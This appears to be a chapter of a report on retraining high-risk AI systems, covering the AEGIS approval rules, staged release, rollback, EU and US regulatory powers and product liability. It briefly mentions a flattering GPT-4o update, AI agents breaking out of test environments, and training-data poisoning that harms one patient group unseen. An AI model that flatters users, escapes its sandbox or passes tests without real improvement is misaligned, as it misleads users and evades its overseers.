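AEGIS turns test results into one of four decisions on a new version: approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. It can also raise an alarm about the version already in use. The alarm is separate because a new version may be unfit for release while the old one is also failing. In the sepsis experiment, the first model had a sensitivity of 0.723. Afdideh and colleagues manipulated the data from the seventh round onward to trigger different outcomes.

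| Round | Sensitivity | Specificity | New version | Alarm about version in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.809 | 0.881 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | 0.702 | 0.950 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approval | Yes |
| 9 | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approval | No |
| 10 | 0.428 | 0.999 | Rejection | Yes |

The model from round 7 went to clinicians because its sensitivity was 2.1 points below the first model's, and the tolerance was 1.5. It still met the absolute minimum of 0.65, so only the comparison with a fixed reference, the first model, caught the drop. In round 10, sensitivity fell below that minimum.

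The other rows show how much depends on the details of the rules. AEGIS approved the version in round 8, although it was slightly less sensitive than the one in round 7. Afdideh and colleagues report that a simpler form of their rules, without the separate alarm, would have sent it to review. In round 9, false alarms had risen from 67 to 144 for every 1,000 patients without sepsis, but the new version still got full approval because its specificity was above the lower limit of 0.60. The study is a journal article, unlike the three preprints, but Afdideh and colleagues do not claim clinical validation, and the thresholds are illustrative. A company that copied the structure of the rules would still have to set every limit based on the harm at stake.

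### Releasing in stages

Tests on past patients can't show how nurses will react to the new version or whether it works with every hospital's equipment. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update before releasing it to hundreds of millions of users at once. A staged release limits the damage from problems that tests miss. The company can first run version 2 in the background, where nobody sees its ratings, then release it to a few hospitals and later to the rest. At each stage, the company has to stay within what its approval or change plan allows.

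In this invented example, 40 hospitals use the triage model, each sees 1,000 patients a week, and one patient in ten is an emergency. The company first releases the new version to two hospitals for four weeks, during which they see 800 emergencies. At the old detection rate of 90%, the model would miss about 80 of them. If the new version catches only 85%, it will miss about 120, far more than chance would explain. The fault would then cause about 40 additional missed emergencies, compared with about 800 if the company had released the new version to all 40 hospitals for the same four weeks.

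A drop from 90% to 89% would mean only eight more misses, which could easily happen by chance. The first stage can therefore reveal a large fault but not a small one, and it doesn't replace the non-inferiority test. Two large city hospitals would also be a poor choice for this stage if the other 38 are small and rural.

The company will want to check the results as they come in, but repeated checking makes ordinary confidence bounds unreliable. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit. They recalculated a standard confidence bound after every five cases and stopped as soon as it looked good enough. This passed 33% of the updates, although the intended error rate was 5%. Methods designed for continuous checking passed at most 3.3%. The company should either use such a method or set in advance the dates on which it will decide whether to extend the release.

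### Monitoring and returning to the approved version

After release, the company can monitor how well the model does on recent patients and whether the patient population has changed. It can check for changes in the population right away, but it has to wait for patients' outcomes to measure the model's performance.

AEGIS does the second by comparing the distribution of each input, such as temperature or heart rate, with its distribution in the earlier data. Afdideh and colleagues tried this on real records from two hospitals, with 100 batches from each. At their lower warning threshold, batches of 500 patients from the other hospital always triggered a warning, batches of 200 did 11% of the time, and batches of 100 never did. Batches from the same hospital as the earlier data caused no false warnings. A hospital with 1,000 patients a week would collect a batch of 500 in a few days, but one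 with 50 a week would need ten weeks.

This check looks at each input separately, so it misses changes in how the inputs combine. It also misses changes in what they mean, which can happen in an outbreak of a new virus. Afdideh and colleagues also warn that someone could corrupt the training data in a way that harms one group of patients without lowering the overall scores. Monitoring the model separately for each known patient group helps only if the harmed group is among those recorded.

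Limits that are too tight also cause trouble, because staff who get many alarms over very small drops will start to ignore them. In the brain-tumour experiment, any fall in the score on new data from one round to the next raised an alarm. One alarm followed a drop from 0.748 to 0.745, although individual patients' scores varied by about 0.3 around the average.

The company should decide before release which events lead to withdrawal, who may order it and how quickly it must happen. For example, the company might withdraw version 2 from all hospitals if sensitivity in any age group falls below the agreed limit by more than chance would explain. After a single unexplained death, it might suspend the model at that hospital and investigate there first. Whoever has the authority to order these steps shouldn't have to wait for proof that version 2 caused the harm, because restoring version 1 is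 quick and reversible.

Going back to version 1 is quick only if the company has prepared for it. Version 1 has to remain installed, or at least ready to install, and must still accept data from the monitors that hospitals use now. If other systems have adapted to version 2's ratings, their suppliers need to know about the switch. The company should also keep the ratings that version 2 gave, so that doctors can find patients who may have waited too long and examine them again.

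Going back to the approved version doesn't help if that version is failing too. This happened in round 10 of the sepsis experiment, when no new version was acceptable and the old one had triggered an alarm. Afdideh and colleagues say this situation needs more than an ordinary rollback and should be escalated to the regulator. In an emergency department, the safest course may then be to switch the model off, keep the fixed oxygen rule running and let nurses set the urgency levels themselves. The hospital needs enough trained staff on each shift to do that.

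## When a regulator recommends or orders retraining

An authority, not just the provider, can prompt retraining. Suppose it finds that the triage model catches only 76% of emergencies in patients over 85, below the 84% minimum in the technical file. It could just point out the deficiency, recommend a remedy such as retraining on more records of older patients, or order the provider to correct the fault by a deadline. Whoever issued the approval could suspend or withdraw it, even if nobody yet knows how to repair the model.

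| Act | Who can do it | Can the provider choose another remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing out a deficiency | Notified bodies and public authorities | Yes |
| Recommending a remedy | Public authorities; notified bodies only within narrow limits | Yes, if the alternative meets the requirements |
| Ordering corrective action | Public authorities | Usually the method, but not the result |
| Suspending or withdrawing approval | Notified bodies for their own certificates, the FDA for its approvals | No, but a timely repair may prevent it |

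### Refusing or suspending a certificate in the EU

A notified body that refuses a certificate under the AI Act's own procedure must give detailed reasons, but it normally leaves the remedy to the provider. The one exception, in point 4.6 of Annex VII as reproduced by SpringLex, is a system that fails the requirement on training data. The provider must retrain that system before applying for a new conformity assessment, and the refusal must also explain what was wrong with the data.

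For example, a notified body might refuse to certify a facial recognition system because only 3% of the training images show people with dark skin and the error rate for them is four times as high as for other people. The provider must then retrain the system, but it can decide where to get new images and how to train on them. It can't apply again with the old parameters and an added manual check for the affected people.

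The rule is harder to apply if the data were good but the provider kept poor records of where they came from. The Act's data requirement also covers these records, so read literally, it would require the provider to retrain the same model on the same data. A notified body could sensibly treat this as a documentation fault instead. There is no ruling on this because the high-risk rules have not started to apply.

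The European Parliament and Council kept this retraining rule for regulated products when they rewrote Article 43(3) in 2026, so it will apply to the triage model from August 2028. The rest of point 4.6 does not carry over, so medical-device law still governs the refusal itself.

After issuing a certificate, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality system and may run more tests on the certified AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, certificates last at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products, and an extension requires a reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

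The notified body therefore can't order retraining, but it can set a deadline for the provider to fix the problem or lose its certificate. The provider might meet that deadline by retraining the model, restoring an earlier version or repairing the surrounding software. A provider can also lose a certificate through the notified body's fault. If an authority suspends or withdraws a notified body's designation, Article 36 (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36* page) says the authority must examine the certificates that body issued and require it to suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted.

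### Orders from public authorities in the EU

Most of the listed uses, including recruitment, involve no notified body, so only a public authority can intervene. The European Commission's *Article 79* page describes the procedure. If a national market authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it evaluates the system. If it finds a breach, it requires the company to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it from the market or recall it, within 15 working days at most. The company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. If it doesn't act adequately, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system. Medical devices mostly follow the equivalent procedures in their own law.

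Fifteen working days is very little time to retrain a model properly. If an authority finds that a recruitment system ranks women below equally qualified men, the vendor might need two months to collect better data, retrain the model and test it. To meet the deadline, the vendor would probably have to switch off the ranking or return to an older version without the fault, and release the retrained model later.

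If an authority finds that a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 82 also lets it require measures to remove that risk, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 82* page shows. Retraining would not fix paperwork faults such as a missing declaration of conformity, which have a separate procedure. The authority first asks for a correction and restricts the system only if the fault persists, according to the European Commission's *Article 83* page.

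The AI Office supervises certain systems directly, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Before it finds a breach, it must send the company preliminary findings that explain the measures it is considering or recommends the company take. The company can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding. Otherwise the Office can order the necessary measures and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company fails to carry them out. The Office must publish these decisions, which may eventually show whether it prescribes retraining or only the result it wants.

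General-purpose models have no certificate to suspend, but the Commission has had direct powers over their providers since August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three measures it can request:

- steps to meet the provider's basic duties, such as documentation;
- measures to reduce risk, if an official evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU;
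- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The article doesn't mention retraining, but a provider could propose it during talks with the AI Office, for instance to make a model refuse to help with cyberattacks. If the Commission accepted the proposal as a binding commitment, the provider would have to go back to the Commission before using an output filter instead.

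As far as is known, the Commission has so far taken only the first step, asking for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

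After several incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall over particular incidents before. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By early October there was no public sign that the Commission had ordered anyone to retrain a model.

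### Deficiency letters and recalls in the United States

If the FDA finds a gap in a 510(k) application, it usually requests additional information and puts the review on hold. The company can supply more evidence, argue that the concern is mistaken or change the device. Suppose the FDA asks why the triage model performs worse in small hospitals. The company might show that the difference was due to chance, limit the product to larger hospitals or retrain the model.

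When the FDA writes to say that one of the highest-risk devices is not approvable, it must describe the deficiencies and, where practical, identify measures that would make the device approvable (21 CFR 814.44). An FDA reviewer may therefore have to suggest a remedy that a European notified body would need to be careful about suggesting.

Companies start most device recalls voluntarily, either on their own or at the FDA's request. A recall can involve returning the product or correcting it where it is in use, including through a software update. If there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and to warn users. The FDA can then order a recall after giving the company a chance to be heard. It can also suspend or withdraw premarket approval after offering the company a hearing.

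US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has no approval to suspend. If NHTSA makes a final decision that a vehicle has a safety defect, it can order the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect free of charge. The manufacturer chooses between repair, replacement and refund, and a software update counts as a repair. Manufacturers usually agree to a recall before NHTSA reaches a final decision.

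### From an official concern to new driving software

Tesla's 2023 recall of its "Full Self-Driving Beta" software shows how this works. The software steered, braked and accelerated in city traffic, but the driver had to supervise it and remained responsible. Tesla described the sequence of events in its recall report (NHTSA 23V-085).

On 25 January 2023, NHTSA told Tesla that it had concerns about the software in four situations and asked the company to file a recall:

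- entering intersections when the traffic light had been yellow for some time;
- stopping too briefly at some stop signs;
- adjusting speed where the limit changed;
- driving straight on from a lane meant only for turning.

Over the following days, NHTSA and Tesla met several times to discuss these concerns and the software changes Tesla proposed. On 7 February, Tesla decided to recall 362,758 cars, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. It paused releasing the software to new users until the remedy was ready, and began sending the update over the air in March.

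NHTSA pointed out the deficiency and asked for a recall, but it didn't order one or prescribe the repair. Tesla designed the repair and did not need NHTSA's approval to release it. The first updates therefore went out less than two months after NHTSA officially raised its concern.

In the recall report, Tesla described the behaviour it intended to improve but did not say whether it had retrained neural networks, changed written rules or done both. The report also contains no test results from before or after the update. The case is good evidence that an authority's concern can lead to new driving software without an order, but it provides little evidence of how well the software worked afterwards.

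### Why an assessor may not design the remedy

*Article 31*, as published by the European Commission, bars notified bodies, their top managers and their assessment staff from direct involvement in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. It also bars them from any activity that could conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. For regulated products, a notified body approved under sector law must meet the same independence rule before it can assess compliance with the AI requirements.

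Suppose the triage company's assessor advises it to retrain with every record of a patient over 85 counted five times, and the company then submits a version 2 that raises twice as many false alarms. The assessor can't reject version 2 without admitting that its own advice was bad, so it may be tempted to overlook the problem or look for evidence that supports its advice. An assessor that sells advice also has a financial reason to find faults that only its advice will fix, in addition to the financial interest it already has through its contract with the company.

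The line between explaining a fault and advising how to fix it is not sharp. An assessor can certainly report that the model catches 76% of emergencies in patients over 85 and that these patients account for only 2% of the training records. In doing so, the assessor implies that more such records are needed without recommending it. Choosing the number of records or the training settings would be much closer to consultancy. EU medical-device law helps a little by expressly allowing notified bodies and manufacturers to exchange technical information and regulatory guidance. Article 31 of the AI Act has no such provision, but the requirement to explain faults in training data means that a notified body must do more than refuse a certificate.

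A serious argument for allowing assessors to give more advice is that it could speed up repairs. An assessor that has seen 50 triage models may recognise within an hour a problem that takes a small company months to find. Suppose each attempt at a repair takes six months, including the new assessment, and has a one-in-three chance of passing. The company will need three attempts on average, or 18 months. If a hint from the assessor doubled the chance, the average would fall to nine months. When the product is already in use, the longer wait may harm patients.

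To keep most of this benefit, the assessor can describe the fault, the evidence for it and the result a new version must achieve, and leave the method to the company. A consultant with no part in the assessment can help with the method. The assessor should also withhold some test cases. If it gives the company all 40 cases the model got wrong, the company can train the model on them, and the model can then pass the same test without doing any better on other patients.

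Public authorities have more freedom to advise. The 2026 amendment allows national authorities to give guidance and advice on the AI Act, particularly to smaller companies. They don't earn consultancy fees, but an official who recommended a remedy may still be reluctant to find fault with it. The AI Office is in an especially awkward position because it can tell a company what measures to take and is also responsible for the conformity assessment of some of the same systems, though it must delegate that work to notified bodies. Having different staff give the advice and supervise the assessment would reduce the conflict, but the amendment doesn't expressly require this.

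### Whether official advice replaces testing or approval

Neither the AI Act nor US device law exempts a new model because an authority recommended or ordered the retraining. Annex VII of the AI Act explicitly requires a provider that has retrained after a refusal to apply for a new assessment. For a product already on the market, the definition of a substantial modification has no exception for official orders. The provider is unlikely to have planned the retraining in its first assessment, and the retraining is meant to change how well the system complies, so the provider still needs either a new assessment or a supplement to the certificate.

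A new assessment can take months, which makes it even harder to meet a market authority's 15-day deadline by retraining.

In the United States, the 510(k) rule on significant changes also applies to repairs. A company with premarket approval can make some safety-related changes to labelling and manufacturing controls before the FDA approves them, but retraining a model is a design change, so it doesn't qualify.

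Testing is also necessary because an authority that correctly identifies a fault can still be wrong about how to repair it, and even a repair that works as designed may not be enough. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation into crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and checks on driver attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing its own preliminary tests and crashes in cars that had received the remedy.

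A regulator's advice doesn't normally transfer responsibility to the regulator. Under the AI Act, the company remains responsible for corrective action on all its affected systems. If an authority identifies only the fault, the company chooses the repair itself. The company's position would be stronger if a binding order left it only one way to comply and that way caused the harm, since product liability law has a limited defence for compliance with legal requirements. No court appears to have decided such a case about retraining an AI model.

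### Suing a certifier

Someone harmed by a retrained model might also sue the body that certified it. The closest EU precedent concerns breast implants. In 2008, Elisabeth Schmitt received implants in Germany that a French manufacturer had made with unapproved industrial silicone. She had them removed after French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010. The manufacturer had become insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had audited its quality system. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices.

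According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), a notified body had no general duty under the medical-device directive of the time to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, including deciding whether the certificate could stand.

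The Court also held that notified bodies are involved to protect the people who use the devices, but this did not automatically give Schmitt a claim. National law decides when a notified body is liable to users, as long as it treats such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and doesn't make them impossible in practice. Palmer and Campbell (2017) also stress in *Defective medical devices* that the ruling leaves direct liability to national courts.

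Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent in the same scandal. EU medical-device law now requires unannounced audits, so a notified body can no longer rely on the first part of the ruling.

The distinction between a general duty and a duty to act on evidence would still matter for AI. If three hospitals told the notified body that version 2 misses heart attacks in women and the body did nothing, an injured patient would have a stronger argument than if nobody had reported a problem and only an unusual test could have found it. The patient could also point out that the AI Act requires a notified body to run adequate tests itself when it isn't satisfied with the provider's. The dispute in *Schmitt*, by contrast, was about checking a manufacturer's quality system.

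Article 31 requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless their state assumes the liability or does the assessment itself. This requirement makes a successful claimant more likely to be paid, but it doesn't give anyone a right to sue. No court seems to have decided yet whether a notified body is liable for certifying a faulty AI model, retrained or not.

### Suing a public regulator

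Claims against public regulators are usually harder to win. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the federal government but excludes those based on officials' use of policy discretion. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court used this exception to block claims that the FAA had negligently certified aircraft. The FAA had checked only some of the manufacturers' work, and the Court treated the choice of how much to check as a protected decision.

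The exception doesn't protect officials who ignore a specific legal duty. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court allowed a claim that a federal agency had licensed a polio vaccine without receiving safety data that the rules required. On this reasoning, a patient would struggle with a claim that FDA reviewers gave too little weight to a drop in a retrained model's sensitivity. A claim that they cleared the model without a legally required test report would have better prospects.

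A person harmed by the European Commission can claim compensation from the EU, but must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, and that the breach caused them damage. The more discretion the rule leaves, the harder it is to show such a breach. For national regulators, the Court of Justice accepted in *Peter Paul* (2004) that Germany could bar depositors from suing over poor banking supervision, because EU banking rules gave depositors no right to compensation. It is undecided whether the AI Act gives people harmed by an AI system a stronger position against the authorities that supervise it.

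Under the 2026 amendment, a notified body acts on behalf of the Commission when it carries out an assessment delegated by the AI Office. A person harmed by the certified system might therefore argue that the Union is responsible for the body's mistakes, while the Commission might reply that *Schmitt* leaves the claim to national law. The amendment doesn't settle this, and no such assessments have taken place yet.

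## Who is responsible for harm after retraining

In an invented case, an 88-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with nausea and back pain. Version 2 of the triage model gives her a low urgency level, so she waits three hours, and the delay in treating her heart attack permanently damages her heart. Version 1 would have rated her urgent.

A regulator would ask whether the company was allowed to release version 2 and had tested it properly. The patient's claim for compensation is a matter of liability law. Skipping a required assessment is illegal even if nobody gets hurt. If someone is injured, the company may have to pay them even though it followed every rule. The AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority but gives them no right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, so in the EU the patient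 would rely mainly on product liability law and national negligence rules.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act determines who holds the provider's duties after someone else changes a high-risk system. According to the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a hospital, distributor or other outsider becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

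- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

If the hospital's fine-tuning is a substantial modification, the hospital needs its own technical documentation, risk management and conformity assessment. The triage company stops being the provider of that system but remains the provider of the unmodified copies in other hospitals. The article allows a contract to allocate the duties differently after rebranding, but has no such wording for modifications, so the hospital probably can't avoid becoming the provider by getting the company to accept the duties in a contract.

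The company still has to help the hospital. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 25 has specified that this includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted technical access for testing. If the company knows that version 1 underrates people whose heart medicine keeps their pulse low, it has to tell the hospital. The article also protects trade secrets, and it doesn't settle whether targeted access can include the model's parameters.

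EU medical-device law already has a similar rule. Under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who alters a device on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A separate exemption covers devices that hospitals make and use themselves, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. It is unclear whether a fine-tuned commercial product could qualify.

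### Banning modification

The original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general document assistant can prohibit such changes in its terms. If a hospital then turns the assistant into a triage tool, the hospital becomes the provider and has to produce the evidence without the company's help.

The triage company can't easily use this exception because its product is already high-risk, so a hospital that fine-tunes it doesn't change it into a high-risk system. The company could still forbid fine-tuning by contract and sue a hospital that ignored the ban. But the hospital would remain the provider of the fine-tuned version, and the company would probably still have to cooperate.

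CERRE lists several open questions about these bans, including where a provider has to state one and whether it must also take technical steps to enforce it. It is also unclear how a ban affects Article 25(4), which requires suppliers of AI models, tools and components to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and access the provider needs. Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. If the triage company builds on a language model whose terms exclude medical use, the supplier may therefore be free of one duty to cooperate but still have the duty in Article 25(4).

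A written agreement would be especially useful when a supplier updates its model, because it could require 60 days' notice and access to the old version during that time. But CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that supply chains are often more complex and change faster than the roles in the Act. A triage company may have no direct contract with the firm that trained the model it uses.

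### No duty to tell the original provider

CERRE found no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider about a change, and the amended Article 25 doesn't add one. A hospital could fine-tune the triage model in March without telling the company. If it reported a missed heart attack in May, the company might run version 1 on the patient's data, get the correct rating, and mistakenly conclude that a nurse had entered the wrong readings. The company might also send an update that overwrites the hospital's changes or doesn't work with its adapter.

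It is equally unclear whether providers must look for modifications themselves. CERRE considers this difficult or impossible for a company that offers a general-purpose system online to many customers. The triage company has only 40 customers, and its software could check whether the installed parameters match the released ones. A contract requiring hospitals to report changes would be even cheaper, and neither side has much reason to refuse it.

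### The EU's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause. An injured person has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, and the directive's recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024).

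The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

Retraining may therefore determine which rules apply. Suppose a hospital installs version 1 in October 2026 and receives version 2 a year later. Recital 40 of the new directive treats a product that is substantially modified, including by a software update or continued learning, as newly supplied at the time of the modification. The new rules should apply if version 2 is a substantial modification. Otherwise, the company can argue that the hospital still has the product it installed in 2026, so the old rules apply.

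The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless it is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The directive doesn't cover someone who loses a job opportunity because a retrained recruitment system ranked her unfairly. She would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

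A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, calls this a new criterion and notes that the directive pays limited attention to it. If a triage model learned from ward records to treat confused elderly patients as less urgent, the manufacturer couldn't dismiss the problem just because the model learned this in the hospital.

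### Control and the defences

Much depends on whether the manufacturer still controls the product. Control includes making or agreeing to updates and modifications, but also merely having the ability to supply updates. The triage company usually keeps that ability for years after the sale, so retraining affects most of its defences:

| Defence | Effect after retraining |
|---|---|
| The defect did not exist when the product went on the market | Unavailable if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control |
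| The defect is due to compliance with legal requirements | Available only if the law required the feature that caused harm |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time | The relevant knowledge includes what science learned while the manufacturer still had control |
| The defect of a component is due to the design of the whole product or its manufacturer's instructions | Available to the supplier of an underlying model |
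| The defect is in a part that the modification did not affect | Available to a modifier, but hard to prove for a neural network |

In the case of the 88-year-old patient, the company can't defend itself by showing that version 1 was safe when it went on sale. It can also be liable for failing to retrain, if the product needed an update to stay safe and the company could have supplied one. Releasing a better version later doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. This rule protects a company that improves version 2 after the patient's injury, but not one that knew version 2 missed heart attacks and waited a year to release the fix.

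Certification is not a defence, because a certificate permits the company to sell version 2 but doesn't require version 2 to miss heart attacks. The defence of compliance with legal requirements would apply if an authority ordered the company to stop using age as an input and the model then misjudged elderly patients for that reason. Even then, the company would have to show that it had no safer way to comply, such as withdrawing the model until it worked without age.

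The last defence suits products with separate parts, and a retrained neural network doesn't have them. The defence is easier to use if the hospital trained an adapter, because the hospital can remove the adapter and run the original model on the same patient.

### Evidence and time limits

A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. For a retrained model, this might include the test results, the reasons for the chosen margins and earlier complaints. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the patient shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this type of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes a defect or causal link once the patient shows that it is likely. The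 company can rebut all these presumptions.

Suppose the company believed its retraining was within the original plan, but an authority later decides that version 2 needed a new assessment. The patient could argue that the missing assessment breached a mandatory safety rule. The company could reply that the safety rules are the ones on accuracy and risk management, that version 2 met them, and that the assessment is only a way of checking this. The directive doesn't settle whether a missing assessment is itself a breach of a safety rule.

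The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. If a hospital installs version 1 in March 2027 and receives version 2 in June 2030, claims expire in June 2040 if version 2 is a substantial modification and in March 2037 if it isn't. A patient injured by version 2 in 2038 might therefore have no claim under the directive simply because the company had planned the retraining in advance. She could argue that version 2 is a new product, since software counts as a product, but the special rule for substantial modifications would then have little purpose.

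The separate three-year limitation period begins when the injured person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. A later modification doesn't restart it. For injuries that are slow to appear, the ten-year period can extend to 25 years.

### Modifiers and shared liability

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. The directive uses the threshold for substantial modification from the relevant product safety law or, if there is none, a test much like the one in the Commission's *Blue Guide*.

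If several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then seek a contribution from the others. A contract can't reduce the patient's rights. A company is still liable for the full amount if a third party contributed to the injury, for example a nurse who should have overruled the model. The company may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

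A company that builds a small software firm's model into its product can agree in advance not to recover its losses from that firm if the model is defective. A triage company that agrees to this takes on the full cost of its supplier's bad retraining, but the patient can still sue either of them.

### National laws before the December deadline

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and most had not done so by late summer. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by the deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

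If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, its courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but a patient can't normally enforce the directive itself against a private company. The old rules could therefore still determine the outcome of a claim over a product sold in January 2027.

The national laws will also differ. Finland plans to keep excluding the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps the defence for most products. Finland and Sweden also propose making it easier for courts to presume a defect in technically complex cases. Reed Smith points out that the directive expressly lets countries depart from the defence but doesn't expressly let them change the conditions for the presumption. A company that sells the same retrained model in both Finland and Germany could therefore be liable for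 a defect in Finland but not in Germany.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

US liability law mostly comes from the states. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The patient might argue that the triage company was negligent because it tested only overall accuracy, or because it released version 2 despite poor results in patients over 85.

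Product liability claims usually concern a defective design, an error in making an individual unit, or a lack of adequate warnings. Retraining is hard to place in these categories. If a company trains a separate copy for each hospital and one training run goes badly, an injured patient could call the result a manufacturing defect, because that copy differs from what the company intended. If a court agreed, the company would be liable in many states however careful it had been. The company would prefer to call it a design problem, because many courts would then ask whether a reasonable safer design was available.

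It is also uncertain whether a given piece of software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app proceed, but not every court will follow that reasoning.

If a company retrains a model after it injures a patient, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence usually prevents the patient from using the retraining in federal court to prove negligence or a defect. She may still use it for other purposes, such as showing that the retraining was feasible if the company disputes this. Without such a rule, a company might delay fixing a dangerous model for fear of seeming to admit fault.

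### When FDA approval blocks a state claim

Federal law bars states from subjecting medical devices to safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury verdict can count as such a requirement, because it is effectively a finding that the manufacturer should have designed or labelled the device differently. The Supreme Court has reached opposite results for the two main routes to market.

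In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through its 510(k) process, in which it compared the pacemaker with an older device but did not require any particular design. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed.

Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after its balloon catheter burst in his artery. The FDA had reviewed the catheter's safety and effectiveness and given it premarket approval, and Medtronic couldn't make changes affecting safety without the agency's permission. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law barred Riegel's claims because they would have added state requirements to the federal ones. The Court cited old estimates that the FDA spent roughly 1,200 hours on an average premarket application, compared with about 20 hours on a 510(k) application.

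Even after premarket approval, a patient can sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. But under *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), she can't sue under state law merely because the manufacturer deceived the FDA. There is less case law on devices authorised through De Novo, such as Fibresolve. The FDA sets special controls for these devices, and a manufacturer could argue that the controls are specific enough to displace state requirements.

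In the running example, the triage model has 510(k) clearance, so the patient's claim could probably proceed. The clearance might not help the company much at trial either. In litigation over surgical mesh, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to keep evidence of 510(k) clearance from the jury, partly because clearance is weak evidence of safety.

### Updates made under a change plan

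An update under an authorised change plan fits neither case perfectly. The FDA has reviewed the tests that the new version must pass, but not the new version itself. No court appears to have decided whether such an update gets the protection in *Riegel*.

For a device with premarket approval, the answer probably depends on what the patient says the company did wrong. If she argues that the plan should have required a narrower margin, her claim is likely to fail because the FDA approved that margin. She has a much stronger case if the company released a version that broke a limit in the plan. Under the sample plan, version 2 has to catch at least 336 of 400 emergencies in patients aged 85 or over. A patient harmed by a version that caught only 330 could point to a precise federal requirement that the company had not met.

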